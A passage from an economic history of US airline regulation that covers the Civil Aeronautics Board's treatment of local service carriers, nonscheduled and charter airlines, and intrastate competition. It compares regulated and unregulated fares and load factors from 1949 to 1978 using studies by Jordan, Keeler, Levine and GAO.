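| Mail pay, mostly subsidy | $28,871 | $100,255 |
| Mail pay per passenger to or from such a city | $50 | $99 |
| Board's decision | Renewal refused, 1949 | Renewed for four years, 1950 |

The Board compared each airline's mail pay with the money it earned from customers. Florida Airways did very badly, receiving more than seven dollars of mail pay for every dollar from passengers and freight. Pioneer did well because most of its passengers travelled between cities that already had air service. But the experiment was meant to serve people who had no other airline, and on that measure Pioneer cost the government twice as much per passenger. Eads found that the Board renewed every feeder airline that flew the 24-seat DC-3 and offered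 service like a trunk carrier's, and none that used smaller aircraft. The Board refused two more renewals, in 1952 and 1953, again because of the subsidy.

In 1955 Congress made the surviving airlines' certificates permanent, which allowed the airlines to borrow long-term. The Board had opposed the change and had assured the trunk carriers that these airlines would never compete with them on full terms.

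### Subsidies and larger aircraft

The Board's subsidy system gave the local service carriers little reason to keep their costs down. Until 1961, an airline usually received enough to cover its operating costs and interest while it waited for the Board to set a final rate, which also included a return on its investment. The Board could disallow wasteful spending afterwards, but by then the airline had spent the money, and demanding it back might have bankrupted a company the Board wanted to keep flying.

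Pioneer began with nine-passenger aircraft designed for short routes. Within a year it replaced them with DC-3s, partly because it was turning passengers away at busy times and partly because competing trunk carriers used DC-3s. The Board called the DC-3 "inherently uneconomical for local air service" but approved the extra subsidy. When Pioneer bought still larger Martin 202s in 1953, however, the Board refused to subsidise them. Pioneer went back to DC-3s and soon merged into Continental, a trunk carrier. Members of Congress and the industry criticised the Board for this, and it approved later requests from other airlines.

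In 1961 the Board introduced a standard subsidy rate for the local service carriers, which let them keep part of what they saved. This encouraged them to buy more efficient engines, but until 1967 the formula gave them no reason to choose smaller aircraft. By 1969 jets flew 61 percent of their seat-miles. Their average aircraft had about 65 seats, almost three times as many as in 1954, although 165 of the cities they served still produced fewer than 20 passengers a day.

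Annual subsidies rose from $24 million in 1954 to $67.6 million in 1963, partly because the Board added more small cities to the airlines' routes. It gave Frontier 16 new stops, but by 1965 Frontier had dropped ten of them because they drew fewer than five passengers a day. Eads suspected that the Board and the airlines tolerated such stops because they needed the support of Congress, which funded the subsidies.

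The airlines depended on the Board for permission and money. RAND's *A proposal for control of local service subsidies* (1965) suggested using economic incentives, such as having companies compete for monopoly routes. Eads preferred a similar plan, in which airlines would bid for the right to provide a stated amount of service. Neither plan required the government to protect an airline's other routes.

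### Denser routes for the local service carriers

The Board tried instead to reduce the subsidies by giving the local service carriers better routes, a policy it called route strengthening. One method was to move trunk carriers out of small cities, which some of them resisted at first. The Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1952) concerned an order suspending United's service to four California cities, including Santa Barbara and Monterey, while Southwest served the area. The trunk carriers later came to like leaving places where they made little money. Between 1949 and 1964 the Board transferred 78 cities from trunk carriers to local ones and suspended trunk service at dozens of others.

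The other method was to let local service carriers fly longer and busier routes. In 1957 the Board allowed Mohawk to compete with American between Syracuse and New York. Until 1966, however, it barred local carriers from nearly all nonstop flights on routes that a trunk carrier served. The Board hoped that profits on the better routes would pay for losses on those with little traffic, an arrangement known as cross-subsidy. Eads, writing in 1972, thought the arrangement was inefficient and had not worked so far. Cross-subsidy required the better routes to stay profitable, which gave the Board another reason to restrict entry to them.

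Local service carriers also used the Board's procedures to protect themselves. The Board excluded their applications from the large case on service between the Great Lakes and the southeast, but let them give evidence about how a trunk carrier's new route might hurt them. After Delta won its route, two of them, Lake Central and Piedmont, which had been newcomers little more than ten years earlier, asked the Board to restrict Delta's service between ten pairs of cities, according to *Delta Air Lines, Inc. v. CAB*.

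By 1970, after a series of mergers, nine local service carriers flew 27 million passengers a year and served 453 cities. One more merger left eight. They were substantial companies with fleets of jets, but in 1978 they still accounted for under 10 percent of domestic passenger-miles. The largest, Allegheny, had less than half the seat-miles of National, the smallest trunk carrier. Allegheny's average flight covered 243 miles and National's 695.

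Eads concluded that the experiment had mainly produced "nine weak trunkline carriers" at a cost of about $1 billion in subsidies. He thought the Board could have had more trunk carriers at little or no public cost by letting new companies apply directly. He is probably right about the cost of admitting newcomers to busy routes, but the $1 billion also bought flights to small cities, which airlines competing between Chicago and New York would have had no reason to provide. Still, the Board subsidized new airlines for decades while refusing others that asked for no subsidy.

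### Nonskeds and coach fares

The nonskeds entered without passing the need test. In 1938 the regulator exempted airlines that flew no regular service from most of the economic rules in the new Act, but not from the safety rules. The exemption suited small operators who flew when a customer called, since a certificate naming fixed routes made no sense for them.

After the war, surplus military aircraft were cheap and thousands of trained pilots wanted work. Some formed companies with DC-3s or larger aircraft and began carrying passengers between big cities. From 1947 they had to register with the Board, which issued 162 registrations to operators of large aircraft before it closed registration in August 1948. Many of the companies failed quickly. In June 1948 only 109 of the 142 then registered were active. They had 356 large aircraft, compared with more than 1,000 at the scheduled airlines.

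The nonskeds' main contribution was the coach fare. Scheduled airlines had offered a single, expensive class of travel. The nonskeds added seats, cut meals and other services, and tried to fill every aircraft before it left. A DC-4 that usually carried 50 to 55 people could hold 80. In 1948 a nonsked ticket from Los Angeles to New York cost as little as $88, against $143 on a scheduled airline. Puerto Ricans moving to New York could fly for $85 instead of $133.

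Passengers accepted some inconvenience in return. A nonsked might postpone a flight until the next day to sell more seats, and with only a few aircraft it had no spare if one broke down. Some companies gave no refunds. The Board could reasonably object to such practices, but it already had power to act against unfair and deceptive ones without restricting the number of flights.

Scheduled airlines soon copied the coach fare. In November 1948 Capital, a trunk carrier, started a cheap night service between New York and Chicago with the Board's approval. By 1950 the four largest trunk carriers were selling coach tickets too, and the Board pressed them to sell more. Several of the companies that had developed coach service asked for scheduled routes, but the Board turned them down in the Transcontinental Coach-Type Service Case of 1951. An examiner later cited that decision against North American,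 according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *North American Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1957).

### The limits on irregular flying

The exemption covered only airlines whose flights were irregular, but many nonskeds flew almost as regularly as scheduled airlines. The Board counted 1,017 one-way flights by 21 of them between New York and Miami in the second half of 1949, or more than five a day. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Civil Aeronautics Board v. American Air Transport, Inc.* (1952), the Board said that the main purpose of the 1938 Act was to give airlines secure routes, and that the nonskeds were competing on those routes without permission. It planned to shut down the companies that had regularly flown such routes, after a hearing if they asked for one, and to let the genuinely irregular companies continue.

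In 1949 the Board ended the general exemption for large aircraft and required each company to apply for its own. In March 1951 it adopted numerical limits. On New York–Miami, Chicago–Miami and other busy routes, a nonscheduled airline could make three flights in each direction in any four weeks, or 39 a year. Between other cities it could make eight in any four weeks. It could not fly a route on the same weekday in successive weeks. If it made more than three flights in one direction in two weeks, it then had to stop for at least a week, and it could not take these breaks at regular intervals. The Board counted all airports within 50 miles of each other as the same place, so an airline could not avoid the limits by using a nearby airport.

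Two Miami companies, American Air Transport and Miami Airlines, went to court to stop the new rule. Each had made more than 600 trips in 1950, almost all on a few routes, at fares similar to rail coach fares. A trial judge ruled that the Board could not impose the limits on them without a full hearing. On appeal, the three judges of the D.C. Circuit reached three different conclusions and asked the Supreme Court for guidance, which it declined to give. In November 1952, when the exemption was almost fourteen years old, two of the judges joined the third in sending the case back for evidence on what "irregular" service meant.

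A few groups got around the limits by combining several companies. The largest, North American, eventually sold tickets for five nonskeds under one name. Each company could claim to fly irregularly while the group offered a regular service. In 1953 North American took in about $9.3 million from scheduled flying, 38 percent of all nonsked revenue from such flying. The Board shut the group down in 1957.

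The nonskeds' share of the market was small. In 1953 their scheduled flights brought in $24 million, compared with just over $1 billion for the licensed airlines. The $24 million understates what passengers paid, because nonskeds gave ticket agents commissions of up to 45 percent, but even allowing for that, the nonskeds were no immediate danger to the trunk carriers as a group. They mattered more as competitors on a few busy routes, where they could choose their traffic while the licensed airlines also had to serve weaker routes.

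### How the nonskeds became charter airlines

The Board was sometimes more lenient. The nonskeds had flown military cargo and troops during the Berlin airlift and the Korean War, and they had supporters in the Senate and the Justice Department. In November 1955, after a four-year investigation, the Board renamed them supplemental carriers and allowed 49 of them to fly unlimited domestic charters and up to ten scheduled flights a month in each direction between any two cities.

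The licensed airlines and several railroads challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit in *Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1956). They won a partial victory because the Board had not shown that applying for ordinary certificates would be an undue burden on the supplemental carriers. The Board therefore gave certificates to 23 of these carriers in 1959. United challenged those certificates in the same court in *United Air Lines, Inc* and won in April 1960, because they limited the number of flights and did not name particular routes, both of which the law prohibited. The rule against limiting flights let licensed airlines set their own schedules, and United used it to stop the Board from giving other companies a small number of scheduled flights.

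Congress let the supplemental carriers continue until March 1962 while it considered a permanent solution. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Limited Air Carrier Certificates* (1961) contains three competing bills. The Board's own bill would have allowed it to license supplemental carriers and limit their flights. The second would have let them sell individual tickets on 192 flights a year in each direction between any two cities, and given them first refusal on charter work. The third provided only for charter certificates. Later the full Senate favoured keeping some scheduled flights, while the House wanted only charters.

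A law of July 1962 largely adopted the House's position. It limited supplemental carriers to charters, but gave those still selling individual tickets up to two years to make the change. The supplemental carriers lost the last of their scheduled flying in 1964. The law also made them all apply for new certificates, and by the end of 1965 only 13 remained.

Some of the supplemental carriers did very well. World Airways, whose bid for an $89 fare the Board later dismissed, had an operating margin of 36 percent in 1965, mainly from military charters. The supplementals also became important on the North Atlantic, where they carried 32,000 passengers on the most common type of charter in 1963 and 781,000 in 1969. But the Board normally restricted these cheap seats to people who had belonged for at least six months to an organisation that existed for some purpose other than travel. People lied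 about their memberships to get seats, and the Board held the airlines responsible.

### The safety argument

Critics of the nonskeds had a serious argument about safety. Many of the early companies had little money and few staff, and by one comparison their accident record was 14 to 25 times worse than that of the scheduled airlines. By another comparison, made in 1961 after a particularly bad crash, it was 30 times worse.

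These ratios compare a small group of airlines with a very large one, so they can depend heavily on the years chosen. If the nonskeds flew 5 percent of the traffic and had one fatal crash in a year when the other airlines had two, their rate would be almost ten times as high. In a year when they had no crash, it would be zero. The groups also did different kinds of flying, since the nonskeds carried much more military traffic, often in old aircraft. Even so, a gap as large as 30 to one is hard to explain by chance or the type of work alone, and the critics were very likely right that the nonskeds as a group were more dangerous.

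The nonskeds' defenders relied on the record of individual companies. In the Miami case, the trial judge found that both airlines had followed all the safety rules and that "no question of public safety" was involved. The Board had not disputed these findings. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary, the Board's long policy statement of 1950 justified the restrictions by the need to protect licensed routes and enforce the exemption. The summary does not mention accidents.

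Complying with the rules did not guarantee safety. On December 16, 1951, an aircraft crashed at Elizabeth, New Jersey, killing all 56 people aboard. It belonged to Miami Airlines, one of the two companies that had won before the trial judge earlier that year. Within two months, aircraft belonging to the trunk carriers American and National had also crashed in Elizabeth. The Board did not respond by limiting how many flights either trunk carrier could sell.

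The crash with the greatest political effect killed all 74 soldiers aboard a Constellation belonging to Imperial Airlines, a supplemental carrier, in November 1961. Investigators found that the crew was incompetent. The disaster turned opinion in Congress towards the House's plan to confine the supplemental carriers to charters, although the Imperial flight was itself a charter and so would have been allowed under the new law.

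The charter rule could be defended on safety grounds, since an organisation that hires a whole aircraft can check the airline more easily than someone buying a single ticket. But the military had hired the Imperial aircraft on which the soldiers died. Limiting the number of flights was an even weaker remedy, because it did not improve maintenance or training and left a company with less income to pay for them.

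Other measures were better suited to improving safety. After the crash, the military began its own inspections of the airlines it hired. United States Overseas Airlines, one of the largest supplemental carriers, failed an inspection, which contributed to its closure in 1964. The new round of certificates also let the Board turn away companies that were badly run or short of money. A regulator could have done all of this and still let the airlines that passed sell scheduled tickets. The safety record explains why Congress wanted to act, but not why the law banned the kind of flying that competed with the trunk carriers.

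### Cargo airlines and small aircraft

The Board was more open to newcomers that carried no passengers, and was prepared to let them take some of the trunk carriers' business. Several nonskeds had specialised in freight after the war, and in 1946 the Board set 13 applications for cargo-only certificates for a joint hearing. It later licensed a few of the applicants, including Slick Airways and Flying Tiger. Eight trunk carriers challenged its order in the D.C. Circuit in *American Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1951). A few years later, in the Fifth Circuit case *Delta Air Lines, Inc., et al.*, eight airlines challenged temporary certificates that let four cargo airlines carry mail as well as freight.

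The Board relaxed its restrictions most for small aircraft. In 1952 it exempted airlines whose aircraft weighed no more than 12,500 pounds at take-off from having to show that the public required their routes. These airlines, first called air taxis and later commuter airlines, still needed a safety certificate but could choose where to fly. In 1972 the Board raised the limit to 30 seats. An airline could not compete seriously between New York and Los Angeles with such aircraft, but it could serve a town that produced ten passengers a day.

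The subsidised local service carriers had complained for years that manufacturers would not build an efficient small aircraft to replace the DC-3. Eads pointed out that once the exempt, unsubsidised air taxis showed they would buy small aircraft, manufacturers quickly produced several designs without government money. One was the 15-seat Beech 99, which air taxi companies bought in large numbers. By 1972, he wrote, pressure was growing to regulate the air taxis as well.

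Some communities still preferred an airline with a route certificate. In 1974, after lobbying by politicians and businesses in New England, the Board gave one to Air New England, a commuter airline, for small routes Northeast had once flown. News reports called it the first new local service carrier since 1950. Two years later, while reclassifying the airline as a regional carrier, the Board discovered that it had issued the company's certificate on the form for a trunk carrier.

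## Fares, service and profits with and without the Board, 1949–1975

The Board's power over entry and fares covered commerce between states, so an airline that kept its business inside one state needed no route certificate and could choose its routes and fares without the Board's approval. It still had to meet federal safety rules. The federal aviation agency certified aircraft, pilots and mechanics whether or not the Board regulated the airline, according to *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 study by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress.

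Few states have large cities far enough apart to support an intrastate airline, but California and Texas do. Their airlines flew the same aircraft as the trunk carriers, or similar ones, often on the same routes. Economists used these intrastate airlines to estimate what interstate passengers would have paid without the Board.

### Intrastate airlines in California and Texas

Until 1965 California's regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, had no power to keep an airline out of the market, and it seldom interfered with fares. *The Advantages of Free Market Conditions Over Economic Regulation*, a master's paper (Jefferson, 1974), describes competition on the 340-mile route between Los Angeles and San Francisco. An intrastate airline began selling coach seats on the route for $9.99 in 1949. Others, including Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), joined it that year, and two trunk carriers, United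 and Western, started their own coach services in 1950.

PSA was the leading intrastate airline by 1956. It charged $9.99 from 1954 to 1958, while the trunk carriers charged $13.50. By 1961 PSA's fare had risen to $13.50 and the trunk carriers' to $16.45. Fares fell again after another group of newcomers arrived in 1962 and 1963 with cheap second-hand aircraft that jets had displaced. In 1964 passengers could fly the route in a new Boeing 727 jet for $13.50. Eastern did not put jets on its shuttle between Boston, New York and Washington until 1966.

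Several of the California companies failed. California Central, the largest of the early ones, started bankruptcy proceedings in January 1954, a few months after a 37-day strike by its mechanics (Jordan, *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, 1975). But the route still had service, and PSA made money at fares that the trunk carriers considered very low. The industry there survived the "destructive competition" that Congress had feared in 1938.

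Open entry in California ended in 1965, when the Commission gained power over entry. According to Jordan, it effectively closed the main routes to newcomers until late 1969. In 1970 PSA bid for another intrastate airline, Air California, which Jefferson describes as the first attempt of its kind. California is therefore a much better test of open entry before 1965 than after. Still, fares did not jump once the routes were closed. In 1974 the fare on PSA's main route was $16.50, only $3 more than the jet fare ten years earlier. The Commission may have held fares down, or PSA may have had lower costs to recover.

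In Texas, Southwest Airlines (no relation to Southwest Airways, the early feeder airline) planned to fly between Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, routes over which the Board had no say. The state approved its application in 1968, but Braniff, Continental and Trans-Texas went to court to stop it. Southwest did not begin flying until June 1971, after winning in the Texas Supreme Court.

Borenstein and Rose write that the Board also tried to bring intrastate routes under its control, using various legal arguments, and had its greatest success with flights between the Hawaiian islands.

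### Fares by the mile

A 1965 article by Michael Levine, who later worked as a lawyer at the Board, made the first fare comparison to draw wide attention. It compared Los Angeles–San Francisco with Boston–Washington, a route 59 miles longer that only trunk carriers served. The lowest fare from Boston to Washington was $24.65, while PSA charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco in the same kind of modern turboprop aircraft.

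PSA charged $11.43 for 340 miles, or about 3.4 cents a mile. The Boston–Washington fare was $24.65 for 399 miles, or about 6.2 cents a mile. At PSA's rate, the trip from Boston to Washington would have cost $13.41, so the extra 59 miles account for about $2 of the $13.22 difference between the two fares.

Levine returned to the subject in a magazine article. The 1976 fares below come from Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, and the last column is calculated from the same two distances.

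| Route and fare | Year | Fare | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco, PSA turboprop | 1965 | $11.43 | 3.4 |
| Los Angeles–San Francisco, jet | 1965 | $13.50 | 4.0 |
| Boston–Washington, lowest fare | 1965 | $24.65 | 6.2 |
| Los Angeles–San Francisco, in-state fare | 1976 | $22.50 | 6.6 |
| Los Angeles–San Francisco, Board fare | 1976 | $44.00 | 12.9 |
| Boston–Washington, Board fare | 1976 | $51.00 | 12.8 |

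By 1976 someone who bought a ticket in California for a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco paid $22.50, while someone from another state who bought a ticket for the same flight outside California paid the Board's fare of $44. In Texas, the Board's fare from Dallas to San Antonio was $37, while Southwest charged $25 during the working day and $15 at night and at weekends.

Fares per mile are only worth comparing on routes of similar length, because the costs of ticketing, take-off and landing add more per mile to a short trip. Critics of the Board sometimes overlooked this. FEE's *The Effects of Airline Regulation* (1984), an essay from a free-market foundation, repeats a claim by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission that Los Angeles–San Francisco was about as long as New York–Washington but cost half as much. New York–Washington is shorter, at about 205 miles. Jefferson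 gives fares of 12.7 cents a mile on that route in 1973 and 4.85 cents in California in 1974, but some of the gap comes from the difference in distance. Boston–Washington is slightly longer than the California route, so its fare per mile should have been slightly lower.

### Jordan's and Keeler's estimates

The economist William Jordan studied the California airlines in a 1970 book, *Airline Regulation in America*. He compared their routes with Board-regulated ones in the north-east and concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Board, according to *Trends* (1973), a column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. In his 1975 paper, Jordan wrote that the Board had allowed fares as much as 50 to 100 percent above the unregulated level. These estimates are closer than they look, because a fare that would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the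 Board was 47 to 89 percent above the unregulated level.

Jordan's comparison covered few routes, all of them short. In 1972 Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, tried to get round this by estimating what it would cost an efficient airline to fly each of 30 busy interstate routes. He began with the trunk carriers' own costs from 1967 to 1969 and altered the things he expected competition to alter:

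- All seats would be coach seats, fitted as closely together as PSA's.
- Passengers would fill 60 percent of them.
- Airlines would use three efficient aircraft, each over the distances it was designed for: a DC-9 on routes under 350 miles, a Boeing 727 up to 900 miles and a long-bodied DC-8 beyond that.
- Fares would cover a return of 12 percent a year on capital before tax, which Keeler took to be the long-run average for American corporations.

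He then compared his estimated fares with the cheapest daytime fares regularly on sale. Actual fares were 20 to 95 percent higher, and the gap generally grew with distance. According to Reason, the gap was 48 to 84 percent in 1972 data.

Keeler's model came within about 3 percent of the actual fares on the California routes. Because he had built it using PSA's seating and other practices, it was likely to fit PSA. The match suggests that he had added up the costs properly, but it can't show that an unregulated airline flying 2,000 miles would have been run like PSA.

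Edward Kennedy's Senate subcommittee asked GAO to check Keeler's study. GAO got the same results from Keeler's data and methods, although it could not reproduce his figure for the average corporate return and used 10.5 percent instead of 12. It then changed several of his assumptions: it restored first-class cabins, added galleys to some aircraft, allowed for the discounts passengers actually received, let airlines use their aircraft over the distances they actually flew, and replaced much of the cost model with the Board's own. Finally, it applied the result to the trunk carriers' entire domestic business.

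On these assumptions, average fares from 1969 to 1974 were between 22 and 52 percent too high, depending on the year, and passengers would have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The trunk carriers' domestic passenger revenue ranged from $5.4 billion to $8.5 billion a year in that period. GAO also recalculated its estimates, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Actual fares above estimate | Annual saving to existing passengers |
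|---|---|---|
| GAO's main estimate | 22–52% | $1.4–1.8 billion |
| Aircraft no fuller than they actually were | 19–39% | $1.1–1.5 billion |
| Aircraft 72% full, as PSA's were | 39–72% | $1.9–2.4 billion |
| Trunk carriers' actual seating | 6–39% | $0.5–1.5 billion |
| Pretax return of 18%, not 10.5% | 13–40% | $1.0–1.5 billion |

Fares exceed the estimate in every case, but by very different amounts. Seating makes the largest difference at the low end. If the trunk carriers had kept their roomier cabins, the overcharge in the lowest year would have been only 6 percent. Much of what passengers paid for that year was space, and GAO did not value the space or the convenient flights they would have given up. Its estimated savings are therefore larger than the net benefit to passengers. But the Board's cost model overstated costs on short routes, and GAO estimated that a better model would have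 added $325 million to $925 million a year to the savings.

### How far California resembled the rest of the country

Weather could explain some of the difference in Levine's 1965 comparison, because California has milder weather than the north-east and bad weather raises an airline's costs by delaying and cancelling flights. It doesn't explain the difference between Levine's two fares for the same flight, which involve the same weather. It can hardly explain Keeler's result either, because Keeler started with the trunk carriers' costs across the whole country, including those caused by winter storms.

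Traffic density is a more serious objection. Aircraft are easier to fill where more people want to travel, and Los Angeles–San Francisco was the busiest air route in the world in the mid-1960s. Levine replied that low fares had created much of the traffic. Jordan compared the two groups' schedules on the three main California routes and attributed the intrastate airlines' fuller aircraft to management. They matched their flights to changes in demand more closely than the trunk carriers did, though both had access to the same dense traffic. This is a good answer for busy routes, but even Keeler warned GAO that airlines might be unable to fill 60 percent of their seats on quiet ones.

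The intrastate routes were also short, so they offer no direct evidence about flights across the continent. Short flights usually cost more per mile, which makes PSA's low fares more striking, but long flights need meals and perhaps more comfortable seats. The evidence on long routes consists of estimates. While he was at the Board, Levine worked with an economist on World Airways' plan for a coast-to-coast fare, then $79, and they calculated that World would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment with two-thirds to three-quarters of its seats full. The estimate could not be tested because the Board never let World carry out the plan.

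PSA mostly carried people between a few cities, which is perhaps the hardest difference to allow for. Before 1965 it never served more than five airports at once. In 1972 even the trunk carrier with the fewest destinations served 37 cities, and United served 89. A large network needs more staff and more kinds of aircraft, and some flights are worth running half empty because they feed passengers into others. George Eads, who reviewed GAO's work before publication, objected that GAO and Keeler both treated the system as a collection of separate routes. He thought the method was best suited to a few carefully chosen markets. GAO agreed that its totals showed only the rough size of the savings.

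The network also made the trunk carriers' staff look less productive. Jordan calculated that PSA produced 1.27 million seat-miles per employee in 1965, compared with 603,000 for the trunk carriers. After allowing for cargo and other differences, he put PSA's advantage at about 100 percent over the trunk carriers as a group and almost 60 percent over Western, which did much of its flying in California. Some of the gap reflects services that PSA did not offer, such as first-class cabins and additional ticket offices. But Jordan also blamed the Board's entry policy, which he said made each airline run many different kinds of service.

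The California airlines were free of the Board's control of both fares and entry, so these comparisons do not show which control did more damage. The route between New York and San Juan, Puerto Rico, offers limited evidence about the effect of entry alone. In 1956 the Board gave a permanent licence to carry passengers on it to Trans-Caribbean Airways, a former nonscheduled cargo airline with good political connections. According to Levine, fares on the route immediately fell by half. The Board still controlled fares there, so admitting one determined newcomer seems to have been enough to lower them. However, this is a single case, and Levine gives neither the old fare nor the new one.

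### Why high fares led to empty seats

Even with fares this far above an efficient airline's costs, the trunk carriers were generally not extremely profitable, because they spent much of the extra money competing with one another for passengers. They could not cut fares on their own, but they could set their own schedules, so they added flights.

A flight costs nearly the same whether it is full or half empty. Its break-even load factor, the share of seats an airline must sell to cover the cost, is:

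*cost of the flight ÷ (number of seats × (fare − extra cost per passenger))*

Suppose a 100-seat flight costs $3,000 to operate, plus $10 per passenger, and 240 people a day travel on the route whatever the fare.

| Fare | Break-even load factor | Daily flights at break-even | Cost per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 60% | 4 | $60 |
| $85 | 40% | 6 | $85 |
| $110 | 30% | 8 | $110 |

At $85, four flights a day would make a profit of $6,000. But that profit gives each airline a reason to add a flight to attract some of its rival's passengers. Once there are six flights, each carries 40 people and neither airline makes money. If the airlines then persuade the Board that they need $110, they add flights again until there are eight, each 70 percent empty. The higher fare has raised the cost of carrying each passenger without raising profits. In reality, some people would stop flying at the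 higher fares, which would leave the aircraft even emptier until the airlines cut flights.

An airline could not easily stay out of the competition to add flights. Passengers tend to try the airline with the most departures first, so the one with most of the flights on a route won an even larger share of the passengers. George Douglas and James Miller, two economists who studied the problem in 1974, described the contest as largely zero-sum because most of the passengers on an added flight came from a competitor. They concluded that the Board's fares determined how many empty seats the airlines flew rather than how much they earned. Critics called the process the "ratchet effect" because each fare increase meant to restore profits led to more flights and higher costs.

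The figures fit this explanation well. Jordan found that from 1954 to 1965 the California airlines filled 71.2 percent of their seats and the trunk carriers filled 59.1 percent of their coach seats. The trunk carriers had been slightly ahead from 1949 to 1953, when they ran few coach flights and several California companies were failing. Douglas and Miller found that load factors on regulated routes fell as the number of competing airlines rose. Load factors also fell with distance, which makes sense if fares exceeded costs by more on long routes. According to figures in GAO's report, the licensed airlines flew 226 billion domestic seat-miles in 1971 and sold 110 billion, or 49 percent. In the early 1970s the average fell below half for the first time under the Board.

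Even these figures understate the unused space. Levine pointed out that airlines usually put about 250 seats in a DC-10 designed for around 350. With half of those seats filled, the plane carried 125 people, about 35 percent of its design capacity.

Airlines also competed through their choice of aircraft. The Board would not let an airline with older, slower aircraft charge less than a rival with new ones, so keeping an old aircraft meant offering worse service at the same price. This encouraged airlines to buy aircraft that were faster but more expensive to run. The DC-7 cost 10 to 20 percent more to operate than the DC-6B it followed, and according to Levine its only advantage was that it could cross the country nonstop. The trunk carriers sold off aircraft that still had years of use in them, and the California airlines bought some cheaply. Jordan made a rough estimate that the trunk carriers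 would have spent about $315 million a year less on replacing aircraft, or $1.90 per passenger, if they had raised their load factors by a quarter and kept each aircraft for 17.5 years instead of 14. The estimate excludes savings on crews, fuel and maintenance from running fewer flights.

Passengers benefited from frequent flights, which saved them time, and from empty seats beside them, which made flying more pleasant. Douglas and Miller estimated how full aircraft should be, given the value of passengers' time. Actual load factors were too low on all but fairly short routes with a single airline, so most passengers were paying more for the extra flights than the flights were worth to them. People who joined clubs to qualify for cheap charter seats across the Atlantic had shown a similar preference for lower fares over more frequent flights.

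### The fare inquiry of 1970–1974

For most of its history the Board had no formal standard for deciding whether a fare was reasonable. According to Borenstein and Rose, it approved the general fare increases that airlines requested and rejected most discounts. It set a standard in the Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation, which ran from 1970 to 1974.

The inquiry produced a formula that based fares on distance and the industry's average costs. It allowed airlines a 12 percent return and assumed that they filled 55 percent of their seats. The 55 percent assumption was meant to stop fares from rising as aircraft flew emptier. An airline that filled only 45 percent of its seats could no longer expect the Board to approve a fare that covered the cost of the additional empty seats. The Board also made assumptions about seating and how many hours a year each aircraft flew, and told GAO that these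 adjustments had saved passengers about $750 million in 1975.

GAO agreed that the Board had reduced the waste, estimating that the excess in fares had dropped from 52 percent in 1969 to 22 percent in 1974. The Board was probably not responsible for the whole drop, because airlines also cut flights during the fuel crisis of 1973 and 1974, which helped fill the remaining ones. The formula based fares on the average costs of the airlines already in the industry and did nothing to let in an airline with lower costs. The route moratorium was also still in force.

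The Board could discourage empty seats through its fare formula, but it had no power to require airlines to fill a minimum share of their seats. It also tried to reduce the number of domestic flights directly, but court rulings ended that effort, according to *Effective Fuel Conservation Programs Could Save Millions of Gallons of Aviation Fuel* (1977).

### Trunk carriers' profits

The trunk carriers earned far less than the Board intended. In the first half of the 1970s they averaged only 3 percent a year on equity, according to *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* (1982) by Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired the Board in 1977 and 1978.

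His 3 percent is a return on equity, which is the shareholders' money alone, while the Board's 12 percent target was a return on all the capital invested in an airline, including what it had borrowed. If an airline borrowed half its capital at 8 percent and earned 3 percent on the rest, its overall return, ignoring tax, would be 5.5 percent, still less than half of what the Board allowed.

The early 1970s were bad for airlines because fuel prices soared, a recession followed, and they had bought more large jets than they needed. Over a longer period the trunk carriers did better. Keeler put their average return on capital from 1939 to 1966 at about 7.5 percent after tax, roughly the same as for all American corporations. They had good years in the mid-1950s and mid-1960s and poor ones before and after. Some airlines, including Delta, Northwest and Western, did well for long periods, while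 others, such as Capital and Northeast, got into financial trouble.

Profits were disappointing for a fast-growing industry that faced no new trunk carriers. The licensing system raised fares substantially but did not guarantee high profits, because the licensed airlines still competed with each other. They could still gain from keeping newcomers out, because an airline whose costs had risen to match high fares would have been in serious trouble if a company like PSA had started selling seats on its main routes for half the price.

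### What airline workers gained

Some of the money probably went to employees. An airline that agreed to higher wages did not have to worry that a newcomer with lower labour costs would undercut it, and if its competitors also paid more, they could all ask the Board for higher fares. Jordan reports that labour made up 45.7 percent of the trunk carriers' operating costs in 1973, compared with 26.1 percent at Air California and 28.4 percent at Southwest in 1974. Both were young companies with few long-serving, highly paid employees, but Jordan thought the gap was too large for that to explain.

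These percentages do not show how much more the trunk carriers paid each employee. Labour can also make up a high share of an airline's costs because the airline needs more people to do the same work, and PSA's output per employee suggests that the trunk carriers needed more. Jordan considered both higher pay and extra staff likely explanations.

Borenstein and Rose find the evidence on pay less clear than the evidence on empty seats. Pilots won a significant part of the gains from larger and faster aircraft. But from 1958 the airlines had a pact to compensate any member whose workers went on strike, which strengthened management's position, and federal labour law let them delay or block some strikes. Several later studies used the fall in wages after deregulation to estimate the workers' gains at 10 to 15 percent of wages. Some economists think this is too low because unions kept much of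 their bargaining power for years afterwards. If labour was about 46 percent of costs, higher pay on that scale would have added roughly 5 to 7 percent to the trunk carriers' total costs, much less than the gap GAO found between actual and competitive fares.

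## How the freeze ended, 1974–1978

Economists had criticised the Board since the early 1960s. Many travellers joined them a decade later, after repeated fare increases and the end of student and family discounts. *My magic carpet ride*, Grisinger's history of those discounts, describes how the Board angered both the people who lost them and the people who had never qualified.

Fare increases began in 1969, when the airlines' costs were rising and their profits were falling. The Board approved a 3.8 percent increase in April and a larger one in September. John Moss, a Democratic congressman from California, objected that the Board had never investigated whether fares were reasonable and was working out new ones in private with the airlines. He sued, and in July 1970 the D.C. Circuit agreed that the Board had in effect set fares without the public hearing the law required. The airlines then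 filed almost the same fares again, and the Board let them take effect. But Moss's complaints prompted the fare inquiry of 1970–1974.

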